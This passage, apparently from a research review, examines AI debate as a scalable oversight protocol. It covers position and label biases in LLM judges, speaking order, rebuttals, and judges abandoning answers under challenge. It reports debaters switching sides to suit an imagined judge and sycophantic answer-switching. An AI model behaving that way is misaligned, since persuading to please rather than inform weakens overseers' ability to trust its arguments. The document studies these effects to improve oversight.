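| Judge and labels | Verdicts when Pro ended (Pro / Con) | Verdicts when Con ended (Pro / Con) | Fall in Pro's share |
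|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, A and B | 389 / 253 | 215 / 427 | 27 points |
| GPT-3.5, P and C | 408 / 245 | 184 / 460 | 34 points |
| GPT-3.5, 1 and −1 | 238 / 409 | 70 / 575 | 26 points |
| GPT-3.5, Pro and Con | 399 / 218 | 248 / 426 | 28 points |
| GPT-4, A and B | 359 / 291 | 293 / 356 | 10 points |
| GPT-4, P and C | 277 / 372 | 227 / 419 | 8 points |
| GPT-4, 1 and −1 | 286 / 362 | 238 / 411 | 7 points |

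When the sides were named A and B, the last speaker won 64% of GPT-3.5's verdicts and 55% of GPT-4's. Two of the GPT-3.5 rows list more verdicts for one ending (653 and 674) than there were debates, but these errors are too small to explain gaps of 26 to 34 points.

The effects of labels and speaking order can also oppose each other. When GPT-3.5 judged debates in which Pro spoke last, Pro won 61% of the verdicts when labeled A but only 37% when labeled 1, because the judge's preference for the other side's label, "−1", outweighed the advantage of speaking last.

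### Asking for the loser

When the prompt asked for the loser instead of the winner, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 82.0% to 37.7%, well below chance. GPT-4's fell only from 84.5% to 80.9%.

When asked to name the loser, a question it handled badly, GPT-3.5 seems to have replied "B" almost regardless of the debate. Its preference for that letter and for the second position probably decided most of the verdicts. Its accuracy was 37.7%, and its F1 score, weighted by the size of each class, was 24.7%. In the ordinary sample, a judge that always named B, which stood for Con, as the loser would have scored about 40% and 23%. If GPT-3.5 had instead overlooked the word "loser" and kept naming the winner, it would have been wrong whenever it was otherwise right, and its accuracy would have been about 18%.

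Liu and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 explain its evaluation before giving a verdict, and told it not to let order influence its judgment. With Con still in second position, the verdicts moved further towards Pro than shuffling alone would have moved them. The explanation may therefore have added a bias towards Pro that offset the original bias. They tested this only in a pilot, with one model and one pair of labels, and left the question open.

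Shuffling both the labels and their order did not remove all of the bias. GPT-3.5 still favoured Pro, and GPT-4 still favoured Con. A judge may tend to agree or disagree with the motion itself, and rearranging the prompt does not affect that.

### Confident verdicts that reverse

Khan and colleagues used the full swap. Speeches for answer A always appear first in each round of their transcripts, so swapping the two answers changes their order in the list, their letters and the order of their speeches. The positional bias they report is the combined effect of all three changes.

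On a set of 47 questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo showed the largest bias under every protocol. GPT-4-Turbo was about as biased as human judges, except that the humans were more biased when they answered without a debate. GPT-4-Base, a version without the further training that turns a model into an assistant, always picked A.

Khan and colleagues expected verdicts that reversed after the swap to have been close calls. They checked the probabilities that GPT-4-Turbo assigned to the letters A and B, and found that its average confidence was lower for reversed verdicts. But in 25% of cases it was over 98% confident and still reversed its verdict. It is unclear from their wording whether this means 25% of all cases or of the reversals.

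Suppose the judge gives the first-listed answer a probability of 0.98 in both orders. In the logistic model from the previous section, the log-odds are then ln(0.98 / 0.02) = 3.89 both times, so β is 3.89 and the term for the arguments is zero. The judge's near-certainty comes entirely from the order of the answers. In a close call, with a probability of 0.55 in both orders, β is only 0.20.

A designer therefore cannot remove the verdicts that depend on order by discarding the ones the judge is unsure about. However, Khan and colleagues took the probabilities from a prompt that asked only for the answer's letter, and they found GPT-4-Turbo overconfident in general. A judge that writes out its reasoning first might reverse different verdicts, or fewer of them.

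### Why average accuracy can stay the same

Kenton and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite result. They found no significant difference in mean accuracy between judging each question in one order and judging it in both.

Both findings can be true, because the comparison by Kenton and colleagues could not have revealed a position bias. Let a₁ be the judge's accuracy when the correct answer comes first and a₂ its accuracy when the correct answer comes second. Judging in both orders gives an average accuracy of (a₁ + a₂) / 2. The single-order condition has the same expected accuracy, because it randomized the order and so put the correct answer first about half the time. Even a judge that always picked the first answer would score 50% in both conditions.

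The bias did appear in another of their measures, the average position of the chosen answer. Judges' averages often differed from the neutral value of 1.5, more so in debate than in the other protocols. Using both orders also left this average unchanged and only reduced its variance.

Kenton and colleagues sampled 128 questions for each task. With that many questions, each judged once in a random order, the judge from the worked example (right 80% of the time in one order and 60% in the other) would have an expected accuracy of 70%, with a standard error of about 4.1 points. Judging every debate in both orders would lower the standard error to about 2.9 points but take twice as many judgments. Judging 256 different questions once each would take the same number of judgments and also give a standard error of about 2.9 points. A random order is therefore enough for estimating average accuracy,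 as Kenton and colleagues conclude.

For someone who wants advice on a single question, however, a random order leaves the verdict to chance in the 40 of 100 debates where the judge's verdict changes with the order. Khan and colleagues describe this instability, which an average over many questions conceals.

### Tests with GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-7B

Two papers from 2025 tested somewhat later models. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had AI debaters argue over whether claims about COVID-19 and the climate were true. Whether the correct debater spoke first affected GPT-4o's judgments more than those of the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B. The paper's discussion does not give the effect's size or direction, so it does not show whether speaking first helped or hurt.

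In the main comparison on the COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o and Qwen were about equally accurate as judges after a debate, at 69.8% and 70.7%. Accuracy alone would not have revealed that one of them was more sensitive to order. The result also counts against a simple rule that order matters less to more capable judges, which the comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 might suggest.

*Debate-to-Detect* (Han, Zheng and Tang, 2025) tested a more elaborate system for detecting fake news, in which GPT-4o plays every part. An Affirmative side argues that a news item is real, and a Negative side argues that it is fake. The debate consists of opening statements, rebuttals, a free debate and closing statements. One judge then writes a neutral summary, and five others each divide seven points between the sides for a single quality, such as factuality or clarity. The side with more of the 35 points wins.

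Han and colleagues reversed the order in which the sides spoke in debates about 100 fake and 100 real items. This changed 12 of the 200 verdicts, 7 on fake items and 5 on real ones. In a separate test, they replaced the names "Affirmative" and "Negative" with "Supporter" and "Skeptic", which changed 9 verdicts. In each of these 21 cases, the score moved by no more than five points, so the original verdict had been fairly close. They conclude that the system is robust to both changes.

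The results support this for large effects, because even if all 12 reversals had gone the same way, the Affirmative side's share of wins would have changed by only 6 points. Whether speaking order had any effect at all is less clear. The debaters wrote at a temperature of 0.7, so their speeches differ between runs, and Han and colleagues did not report how many verdicts change when the order stays the same. If that number is also about 12, speaking order had no detectable influence. The relabelling test has a similar limitation, because the new names appeared in the debaters' prompts as well as the judges', and the debaters may have argued differently under them.

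The same model thus appears sensitive to speaking order in one protocol and fairly steady in another. The steadiness may come from the summary, which might not preserve who spoke last, and from splitting the verdict among five judges, since a small bias in one score may not overturn the total. Han and colleagues did not test this explanation, and other differences between the studies, such as the topics and the number of debaters, could matter just as much.

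GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-7B were released in 2024, and judges released in 2026 may not share their sensitivities. In the comparison described earlier, Norman and colleagues found position bias in the newer Qwen 3 8B, but they tested it on pairs of separate responses instead of debates.

### Recency, association or a better last reply

Three explanations could account for these results. A judge may give more weight to what it read last. It may associate certain labels with winning or being the better option. Or the last speaker may really argue better, because it can answer everything its opponent wrote and the opponent cannot reply.

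The evidence is strongest for an effect of the labels' associations. Liu and colleagues swapped the labels without moving any speech, so neither recency nor a better reply can explain why verdicts followed "B" or "−1". The test with M and N supports the idea that the preference comes from the way people use the labels. That idea does not explain why GPT-4 preferred C to P while GPT-3.5 leaned towards P. The paper's main text treats GPT-3.5's lean as insignificant, but a paired test in the appendix finds it significant. Designers probably cannot guess which labels are neutral for a given judge and would have to test them.

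Recency fits two of their other findings. The side that spoke last won more often, and so did the side named second in the instruction, whose label was the last one the judge read before replying. If recency were the cause, the effect might be stronger in longer debates. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on IQ2, a collection of transcribed debates that average 17,579 words, more than ten times the length of those from debate.org. GPT-4 again favoured the side named second and the side that spoke last. But the balanced sample contained only 52 debates, 13 for each combination of last speaker and winner, which is too few to show whether the effect grows with length.

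*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) also found that when models ranked the arguments in a debate after plain instructions, how well they did depended on how early or late an argument appeared. The paper suggests that later arguments may be easier to relate to the rest because more context precedes them. However, a model can handle late arguments better without favouring the side that makes them.

Recency cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4-Base always picked answer A in Khan and colleagues' format. That format lists answer A first and has its defender speak first in each round, so a judge that favored whatever came last should pick B.

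Because speakers on debate.org took turns, the hardest possibility to exclude is that the last reply was actually better. The balanced set partly addresses this, since readers gave the last speaker exactly half of the wins there, while GPT-3.5 gave it 64%. But the set doesn't balance the margins of those wins. If the last speaker's wins were more decisive than its losses, an unbiased judge would identify the wins correctly more often than the losses, and would therefore seem to favour the last speaker. The readers may also have overlooked strong closing arguments that the models detected.

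A similar problem arises when each question has a fixed speaking order. In Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, people judged debates about four detective stories. The accuser of the real culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and no story appeared in both orders. Any first-speaker advantage among those human judges could therefore come from differences between the stories.

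In the debates of Khan and colleagues, both sides wrote at the same time, so neither had the advantage of the last reply. Their judges still reversed verdicts after a swap, which shows that verdicts can depend on arrangement even without that advantage. But the swap moved the list, the letters and the speeches together, so recency is only one possible cause. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between simultaneous and sequential turns. That does not rule out an advantage for the last speaker, because if the correct side speaks last about half the time, such an advantage raises accuracy in some debates and lowers it in others.

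The re-listing and rerunning described earlier could separate recency bias from the advantage of replying. If a judge still favours the last speech when the researcher reverses only the order of the speeches in a simultaneous debate, as in the fourth row of the *Halcyon* table, it has a recency bias. If the last speaker gains more when the researcher reruns the same questions with sequential turns, the extra gain comes from being able to reply.

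## Simultaneous turns, rebuttals and the number of rounds

The debater that speaks last gets the final reply, and its text also appears last in the transcript. The designer determines who can reply to what by choosing the turn style and the number of rounds.

### What each debater has read

In the *Halcyon* debate, Debater A defends the fog in speeches A1 and A2, and Debater B defends the illness in B1 and B2. Both have the ship's log, the question and the two answers from the start. The table lists the speeches each debater has also read when it writes each of its own.

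| Speech | Simultaneous turns | Sequential turns, Debater A first |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | None | None |
| B1 | None | A1 |
| A2 | A1, B1 | A1, B1 |
| B2 | A1, B1 | A1, B1, A2 |

In A2, Debater A objects that the log entry about the change of course gives no reason for it. With simultaneous turns, Debater B has not read this objection when it writes B2, so the objection goes unanswered. With sequential turns, Debater B can answer it by quoting the entry for 09:40, when the passenger collapsed. Debater A might have a reply, such as that there was a doctor on board, but it has no speech left in which to make it.

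In a sequential debate of n rounds, the second debater can answer n speeches and the first can answer n − 1. The difference is always one reply, so it should matter most in short debates. With one round, only the second debater can reply, while with five rounds, the second can reply five times and the first four.

Simultaneous turns remove this inequality by giving each side n − 1 replies, but the judge sees less direct exchange. Neither final speech gets a reply, and each reply comes one round after the speech it answers. A debater may also spend a speech attacking a point that its opponent drops in the same round. A one-round simultaneous debate contains no replies. In the mixed style of Michael and colleagues, neither side can tailor its opening to the other's, but one side still gets the last word.

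### A comparison from 2024

Kenton and colleagues compared the two turn styles in debates between copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, which newer models have since replaced. They found no significant difference in judges' accuracy and took this as a sign that the last reply is unimportant. In their main experiments, each debater wrote four versions of a speech and submitted the most persuasive one. For this comparison, debaters wrote only one, so they may not have made full use of the last reply.

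They also shortened debates from three rounds to one and found no significant effect on accuracy. Their debaters take turns simultaneously by default, so the judge of a one-round debate reads two opening statements that don't respond to each other. Their judges therefore did about as well without any rebuttals. Khan and colleagues had earlier found the same for questions about stories that the judge could not read.

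### Debates on subjective questions

A year later, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested both turn styles in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* and found a clear advantage for the second debater. They used questions without an agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction.

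They first recorded the views of four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on 300 questions, asking each question several times and in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which no model's view changed with the wording. The four models then debated each other in all six pairings, with each side giving three speeches of about 200 words each. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates.

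Before a sequential debate, the model that would speak first chose which side to defend, and its opponent took the other. The first model's prompt described a judge whose outlook clashed with the model's own view. For example, a model that put duty above retribution would read that the judge was a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. Models often switched to the side such a judge would prefer, but rarely switched when the prompt described no judge. This persona appeared only in the debaters' prompts, and the actual judge had instructions to be objective.

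Each pairing produced 290 sequential debates, because each model opened once on each question. If speaking order made no difference, the second debater would win about 145 of them. It won significantly more in five of the six pairings, all except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The standard deviation expected from chance is √(290 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 8.5 wins, so a significant excess requires about 163 wins. The second debater therefore won at least 56% of the debates in each of those five pairings, and probably more, since Carro and colleagues call the results highly significant.

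The turn style also changed how some models compared. Carro and colleagues gave each model an Elo rating, a score used to predict how often one player beats another. Based on these ratings, GPT-4o should win about 58% of simultaneous debates against Gemini 2.0 Flash but 49% of sequential ones. The ratings of o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were nearly the same in both formats.

Part of the second debater's advantage may come from the side it defended, because the opening debater always chose the sides. The opener often chose the side that suited the imaginary judge, even though it contradicted its own view, and left its opponent with the side that models normally endorse. If Claude 3.5 Haiku shared the usual view, it would have favoured the second debater's side whatever the order. Carro and colleagues reply that each model argued both sides and opened at least once. This balances the strength of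 the models, but the second debater still always defended the side that the opener rejected. They also acknowledge that when two models chose opposite sides, the second debate repeated the first without exchanging positions.

Their own figures show that this could matter. Over the 12 sequential debates on a question, the judge picked the same side 85.9% of the time on average, which they attribute largely to its prior beliefs. If, in 60% of debates, the opener chose the side that the judge disfavours, the second debater would win 0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.14, or about 57%, even if speaking order had no effect. A researcher could separate the effect of speaking order from the judge's preference for a side by assigning the sides and running every debate with each side opening once.

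### Why the two comparisons disagree

The two results are compatible even if speaking last helps. Kenton and colleagues measured average accuracy, in which the advantage can cancel out, whereas Carro and colleagues counted wins for the second debater. The questions also differed, and speaking last is less likely to change the verdict when one answer is clearly better supported.

The logistic model from the section on measurement illustrates both points. Suppose speaking last adds 0.3 to the log-odds of a side winning. If neither side has the better case, the last speaker wins 57% of the time. If the right answer would otherwise win 88% of the time, it wins 91% of the time when its defender speaks last and 85% when its defender speaks first. Average accuracy stays at about 88%.

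The judges and debaters also came from different model families and generations, and stronger debaters may use a final reply more effectively. Neither experiment varied these factors separately. For now, the subjective-question study gives a reason to avoid fixed sequential turns when the verdict rests on opinion, but it does not reliably estimate how much advantage the last reply gives.

### A proposer and a critic

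*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) tests rebuttals more directly, by removing them. A proposer writes a solution to a problem, and the same model, acting as a critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree with it. The two then write speeches in two simultaneous rounds, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The judge sees the full problem and solution, so the critic's task is to help it check the solution rather than to reveal a hidden text.

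The comparison is an open form of consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution and there is no critic. Unlike the consultant in most earlier studies, the proposer never has to argue for an answer it did not choose. In two shorter versions without speeches, the judge sees either the solution alone or the solution with the critic's opening assessment.

The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where hidden tests determine whether a program is correct, and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from examples and producing a grid that exactly matches the answer. In each pairing, the debater solved more problems alone than the judge did. The largest difference was on the puzzles, where the debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5% and the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

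| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy | Wrong verdicts, full debate | Wrong verdicts, no rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 8.3% | 9.2% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 19.3% | 20.0% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points | 16.9% | 18.0% |
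| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 22.4% | 22.6% |

Only the gains in the first three rows are statistically significant. With these sample sizes, the experiment would probably have detected a gain of 3 to 5 points in the last two pairings, but smaller gains remain possible.

The size of the gain also depended on the judge's prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example itself. With a simpler prompt, the Qwen3.5-35B judge did better under consultancy, and debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points. When Qwen3.5-122B was both judge and debater, the advantage was 3.3 points with the original prompt and 1.9 points, which was not significant, with the simpler one. Scores under debate hardly changed in either case. A critic therefore helps most when the judge is bad at checking answers on its own.

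Extra text does not explain the gain. On the code problems, giving the judge a second proposer's independent solution and defence did not significantly improve macro-F1 for Qwen3.5-35B, and lowered it by 5.6 points for Qwen3-4B.

### Removing the rebuttals

The last two columns of the table compare full debates with debates that stop after the critic's opening. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases, so rebuttals could have changed accuracy by at most 6 percentage points. The actual difference was at most one point, which is a single grid on the puzzles.

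One reason is that there was often nothing to rebut, because the critic was free to agree with the proposer and did so in 67.5% to 82% of full debates, depending on the pairing. Rebuttals might matter more in debates with assigned sides, where the two always disagree. The result is therefore weaker evidence about such debates than the high share of unchanged verdicts suggests.

When the proposer and critic did disagree, another round did not always correct a mistake. On one puzzle, the critic misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7 and declared the colour illegal. The proposer quoted the row again, but the critic repeated its claim. In a programming debate, the critic simulated the code but left out a step that lowers a counter. After the proposer pointed this out, the critic repeated the same faulty simulation.

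The kind of error can also change while the total error rate stays the same. When Qwen3-4B judged debates without rebuttals, it rejected a correct solution in 11.4% of them, up from 7.5%, and accepted a wrong one in 11.1%, down from 14.9%, so the total hardly changed. Without rebuttals, the critic has the last word, which may have made Qwen3-4B, the weakest judge, more sceptical. The other four judges showed no comparable shift. Anyone using the verdicts as rewards should check both kinds of error before dropping the proposer's rebuttals.

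### Judges that summarise the objection

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* explains why debate helped some pairings and not others. It helps only if the critic is better at classifying solutions as correct or incorrect than a judge that sees the solution alone, and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was slightly worse than the judge at this classification (the gpt-oss pairing) or only 0.7 points better (the weaker Qwen pairing). Both critics were still better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage does not predict where debate helps.

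To study the second condition, the researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself, such as by tracing the code or working out the rule of a puzzle. The table shows the share of correct verdicts that involved such checking.

| Judge | Consultancy | Solution only | Full debate | Debate without rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 94% | 98% | 97% |
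| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 78% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 67% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 61% | 53% | 25% |

The last two judges checked less when a critic was present. They treated the critic's objection as testimony to summarise and weigh against the proposer's, instead of as a claim about the code that they could test. Both checked more when the debate included rebuttals, but this did not make them more accurate.

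In one gpt-oss debate, the proposer's program printed 4 instead of 1 for an input of zero. The critic named this input in its final speech, a rebuttal, but misstated the program's output. The judge did not run the program on this input, which would have exposed the error. Instead, it drew up a table that credited the program with a special rule for zero that the code did not contain, and it accepted the solution with a stated confidence of 0.99.

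By contrast, one judge used its critic well. A program was supposed to build a tree with a given sum of subtree sizes, but it accepted sums that no tree can have. Without the critic, Qwen3.5-35B tried the sample inputs and a trivial case, then approved the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum sum, the judge wrote a new test with three nodes and rejected the program.

More checking does not always help, though. In another debate, the proposer and the critic both correctly considered a program sound, but the judge wrongly reported a bug that the line above had already ruled out. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that asking judges to reason before answering made no significant difference or lowered their accuracy. They suspected that weak judges who reason first disregard the debaters' better reasoning. Checking seems to help when the critic points the judge to something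 it can test.

The evidence for this explanation is limited to five pairings, so the paper calls it a hypothesis. Both conditions held in the three pairings with a gain and both failed in the two without one, so the data cannot show whether either condition alone would be enough. The pairings with a gain were also the more capable ones, so general ability could explain the pattern. No human checked the reviewer's labels, but small labelling errors could not explain a drop from 82% to 16%.

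### Five turns of debate against independent advice

Replies could even make a judge less accurate, if a debater with the wrong answer uses them to explain away good objections. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, published results in July that are consistent with this. They had pairs of stronger models answer difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly in science, and kept 620 on which the two disagreed and one was right. A weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, then answered each question under four conditions:

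- The judge answered alone.
- Two independent advisers each wrote five turns of argument without seeing the other's.
- Two debaters argued for five turns and could not change their answers.
- Two models discussed the question cooperatively for up to five turns. In each turn they looked for the point on which their disagreement depended (the crux) and could keep their answer or adopt the other's. The discussion ended when they agreed.

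The table gives the judges' average accuracy over three benchmarks. The last row shows what a judge would have scored by always following the stronger model of the pair.

| Condition | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Five-turn debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Independent advisers | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
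| Cooperative discussion | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger model alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Exactly one of the two answers was right, so choosing at random would give 50% accuracy, about the same as debate. Accuracy after a debate was below 50% in seven of the 12 combinations of models, judge and benchmark. Jiang and colleagues write that interactive protocols generally do better than independent advice. Their results support this for cooperative discussion, which beat independent advice in nine of the 12 combinations, but not for debate, which beat it in only four.

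The reason debate did poorly is less certain. Jiang and colleagues suggest that, on the hardest benchmark, following a long exchange may hurt the judge more than it helps. The judges' instructions also differed between conditions, and with independent advisers the judge could declare that neither was right. Debate did better when the judge was stronger. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it trailed cooperative discussion by 6.3 points for the weakest judge on each benchmark but led by about 3 points for the stronger ones.

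The judge adds little to the success of cooperative discussion. At least 96% of the discussions ended in agreement, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The outcome depends on which model changes its answer, much as it does in a group debate that ends in a vote. The two models can also agree on a wrong answer. GPT-4o was especially changeable, with 50% of its recorded moves going from wrong to right and 36% from right to wrong. On average, the judges would have done slightly better by always accepting the stronger model's answer.

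This last comparison partly reflects the sample, in which one model of each pair was right almost twice as often as the other. Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment on questions where each model was right about half the time, and cooperative discussion again beat debate, in 11 of the 12 combinations. Because they did not vary the length of the debates, the experiment shows how replying compares with not replying over five turns, but not whether five turns are worse than one.

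### Further rounds at test time and in training

In these experiments, further rounds brought no measured gain in accuracy for a judge that reads the arguments of untrained debaters and gives one verdict. The judge benefits from an independent assessment that is better than its own, and it usually has that after the first speech. The likely exceptions are cases where the two sides still disagree and the judge can test what they say. A designer could therefore ask for rebuttals only when the critic objects, though none of the three experiments on rounds, from 2024 and 2026, tested this. Stopping after the critic's opening also cut the estimated cost per puzzle by about half for the Claude models and by nearly three quarters for the Gemini models.

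The value of rebuttals in training is a separate question, because a debater that learns from verdicts can adapt to the format. A debater that expects a reply has a reason to avoid claims its opponent can refute. This incentive is central to the original argument for debate, and it disappears if the protocol never allows a reply. Kenton and colleagues regard the lack of benefit from extra rounds as a mildly negative sign for training, but add that trained models might learn to use later rounds to attack their opponent's earlier claims. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* similarly cautions that speeches that do not change a verdict may still give a model more varied material to learn from. None of these experiments trained models on the verdicts, so they cannot show whether a debater trained without rebuttals would become less honest.

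## Judges that have already given an answer

More rounds also give the designer more chances to ask for a verdict. Suppose three judges read the same *Halcyon* debate. The first reads the whole transcript before giving any answer. The second guessed fog before the debate, a common reason for a ferry to turn back, and that guess is still in the conversation when it reads the speeches. The third gives a verdict after each round. After round 1, it may also choose fog, because Debater B has not yet quoted the entry showing that the ferry met the fog and sailed on.

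The three judges may end with different verdicts, even though a judge's earlier answer adds no evidence about the ferry and so should not affect its verdict. A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the text before it, and for two of the judges that text includes their own earlier answer.

### Holding on and giving way

A judge that has already given an answer can make two opposite errors. The second judge may keep its answer, "fog", after Debater B has refuted it. This would be choice-supportive bias, the tendency to keep an answer and grow more confident in it because one chose it. A judge that had correctly answered "illness" might instead drop its answer at the first objection, however weak. If it does so to agree with the person it is talking to, this is sycophancy.

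A judge can be right to change its verdict. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of conversations with a simulated user, separately scores whether a model keeps a supported position when the user merely insists and whether it revises its position when the user brings new facts or better reasons. Debater B's quotation from 09:14 is a new fact, whereas Debater A's second speech mostly repeats that there was fog. Even a switch to the right answer may have the wrong cause, because a model may be responding to the order or repetition of reports rather than to their strength (*What Counts as Evidence?*, 2026).

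### The same counterargument in two settings

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested how models respond to the same counterargument in a conversation and in a comparison. Eight models answered 300 multiple-choice questions from each of five datasets on common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. The researchers then paired each model's answer and reasoning with a conflicting response from another model. They aimed for the original answer to be right in half of the pairs, and when it was wrong, the challenging answer was right. Six models had an exact balance, but the original answer was right in only 40% of pairs for GPT-4.1-nano and 46% for GPT-4o-mini.

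In the follow-up condition, the model's answer stayed in the conversation, and the user presented the other model's full reasoning and asked for a final choice. In the side-by-side condition, the same model received the question and both responses in a single prompt and judged which was correct. The table gives the switch rates in percent. For the side-by-side condition, a "switch" means the model picked the other model's answer over its own earlier one.

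| Model | Follow-up, all | Follow-up, right prior answers | Follow-up, wrong prior answers | Side by side, all | Side by side, right prior answers | Side by side, wrong prior answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.5 | 27.5 | 45.6 | 31.7 | 22.3 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2 | 23.5 | 49.0 | 26.5 | 13.4 | 39.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 34.4 | 20.8 | 48.1 | 28.0 | 16.3 | 39.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 74.6 | 66.5 | 80.3 | 66.1 | 56.1 | 73.6 |
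| GPT-4o-mini | 37.6 | 26.8 | 46.6 | 46.1 | 35.7 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.0 | 80.3 | 91.6 | 56.5 | 43.4 | 69.7 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 65.1 | 49.6 | 80.6 | 40.6 | 25.7 | 55.6 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 77.9 | 66.7 | 89.1 | 53.4 | 35.5 | 71.3 |
| Average | 56.1 | 45.2 | 66.4 | 43.6 | 31.1 | 55.7 |

Seven of the eight models switched answers more often after a follow-up, and the difference in the overall rate was statistically significant for five of them. The eighth, GPT-4o-mini, switched significantly less often. In both conditions, every model gave up wrong answers more often than right ones.

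### A large change in switching, a small change in accuracy

Suppose half of the prior answers are right. The judge ends with the right answer if it keeps a right one or abandons a wrong one, so the average rates give these final accuracies:

- Follow-up: 0.5 × (1 − 0.452) + 0.5 × 0.664 = 60.6%
- Side by side: 0.5 × (1 − 0.311) + 0.5 × 0.557 = 62.3%

The calculation ignores the roughly 1% to 3% of cases in which a model moved to a third answer. The overall switch rate differs by 12.5 points but accuracy by only 1.7, because two effects nearly cancel out: the follow-up raised the rate at which models abandoned right answers by 14.1 points and the rate at which they abandoned wrong ones by 10.7 points.

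Even this small difference comes almost entirely from two models. By the same calculation, accuracy would rise from about 56% after a follow-up to 63% side by side for Llama-3.3-70B, and from 61% to 68% for Llama-4-Scout. For the other six models taken together, accuracy is nearly identical in the two conditions. Kim and Khashabi call the side-by-side setting the most reliable for correcting errors. That is true on average, but some models, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-4-Maverick, did slightly better after a follow-up.

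The near-cancellation depends on half of the prior answers being right. If 80% were right and the switch rates stayed the same, final accuracy would be 57.1% after a follow-up and 66.3% side by side. Both are well below 80%, so the judge would be more accurate if it ignored every challenge. Real judges might switch at different rates, since these were measured only on questions on which models disagreed. But a balanced sample hides much of the accuracy that a usually correct judge can lose by switching easily.

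### Listing position and other differences

The side-by-side prompt labels its two entries "First Response" and "Second Response". Kim and Khashabi do not report which entry held the model's original answer, or whether they alternated the order, so position may have affected the comparison. If the original answer always came first, a judge that favoured the second position would appear to switch too often in the side-by-side condition, and the true effect of the follow-up would be larger than 12.5 points. A judge that favoured the first position would make the effect look too large.

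A preference for the second position could also explain why GPT-4o-mini was an exception, though this is speculation. Running the side-by-side condition in both orders would show whether it does. The follow-up condition cannot be balanced this way, because a challenge has to come after the answer it challenges.

The final instructions differed too. The side-by-side prompt included an instruction to analyse both lines of reasoning before answering. The follow-up prompt included an instruction to consider the new reasoning and the model's own earlier analysis, but to reply with only a letter in a fixed format. Some of the difference in switching may therefore come from the chance to reason before the verdict. The experiment shows that the two ways of asking, taken as wholes, produce different verdicts, but not how much of the difference comes from the visible prior answer or from a user's objection.

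### Reasoning and casual assertion

Kim and Khashabi also varied what the user said in the follow-up. Some challenges used an impersonal, evaluative style and contained the other model's full reasoning, about half of it, or only its answer. Others imitated a casual user, who might ask "Are you sure?" while suggesting another answer, point out where the two arguments diverged, or state what the answer should be.

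The next table gives the average switch rates for the eight models. The last two columns are calculated from these rates, first assuming that half of the prior answers are right and then that 80% are.

| Challenge | All prior answers | Right prior answers | Wrong prior answers | Final accuracy from 50% | Final accuracy from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% | 60.6% | 57.1% |
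| Half the reasoning | 43.3% | 34.3% | 51.9% | 58.8% | 62.9% |
| Answer only | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% | 57.7% | 73.2% |
| "Are you sure?" with an answer | 53.8% | 42.5% | 64.5% | 61.0% | 58.9% |
| Point of disagreement | 48.6% | 38.1% | 58.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| "The answer should be …" | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% | 58.6% | 38.0% |

Challenges with more reasoning were more persuasive, whether their answers were right or wrong. The models also responded to the quality of the reasoning. Kim and Khashabi had Gemini 2.5 Flash score the reasoning in 319 of the pairs on a 25-point scale. On average, the challenger's reasoning scored 0.9 points higher than the model's own when the model switched answers, and 2.6 points lower when it didn't.

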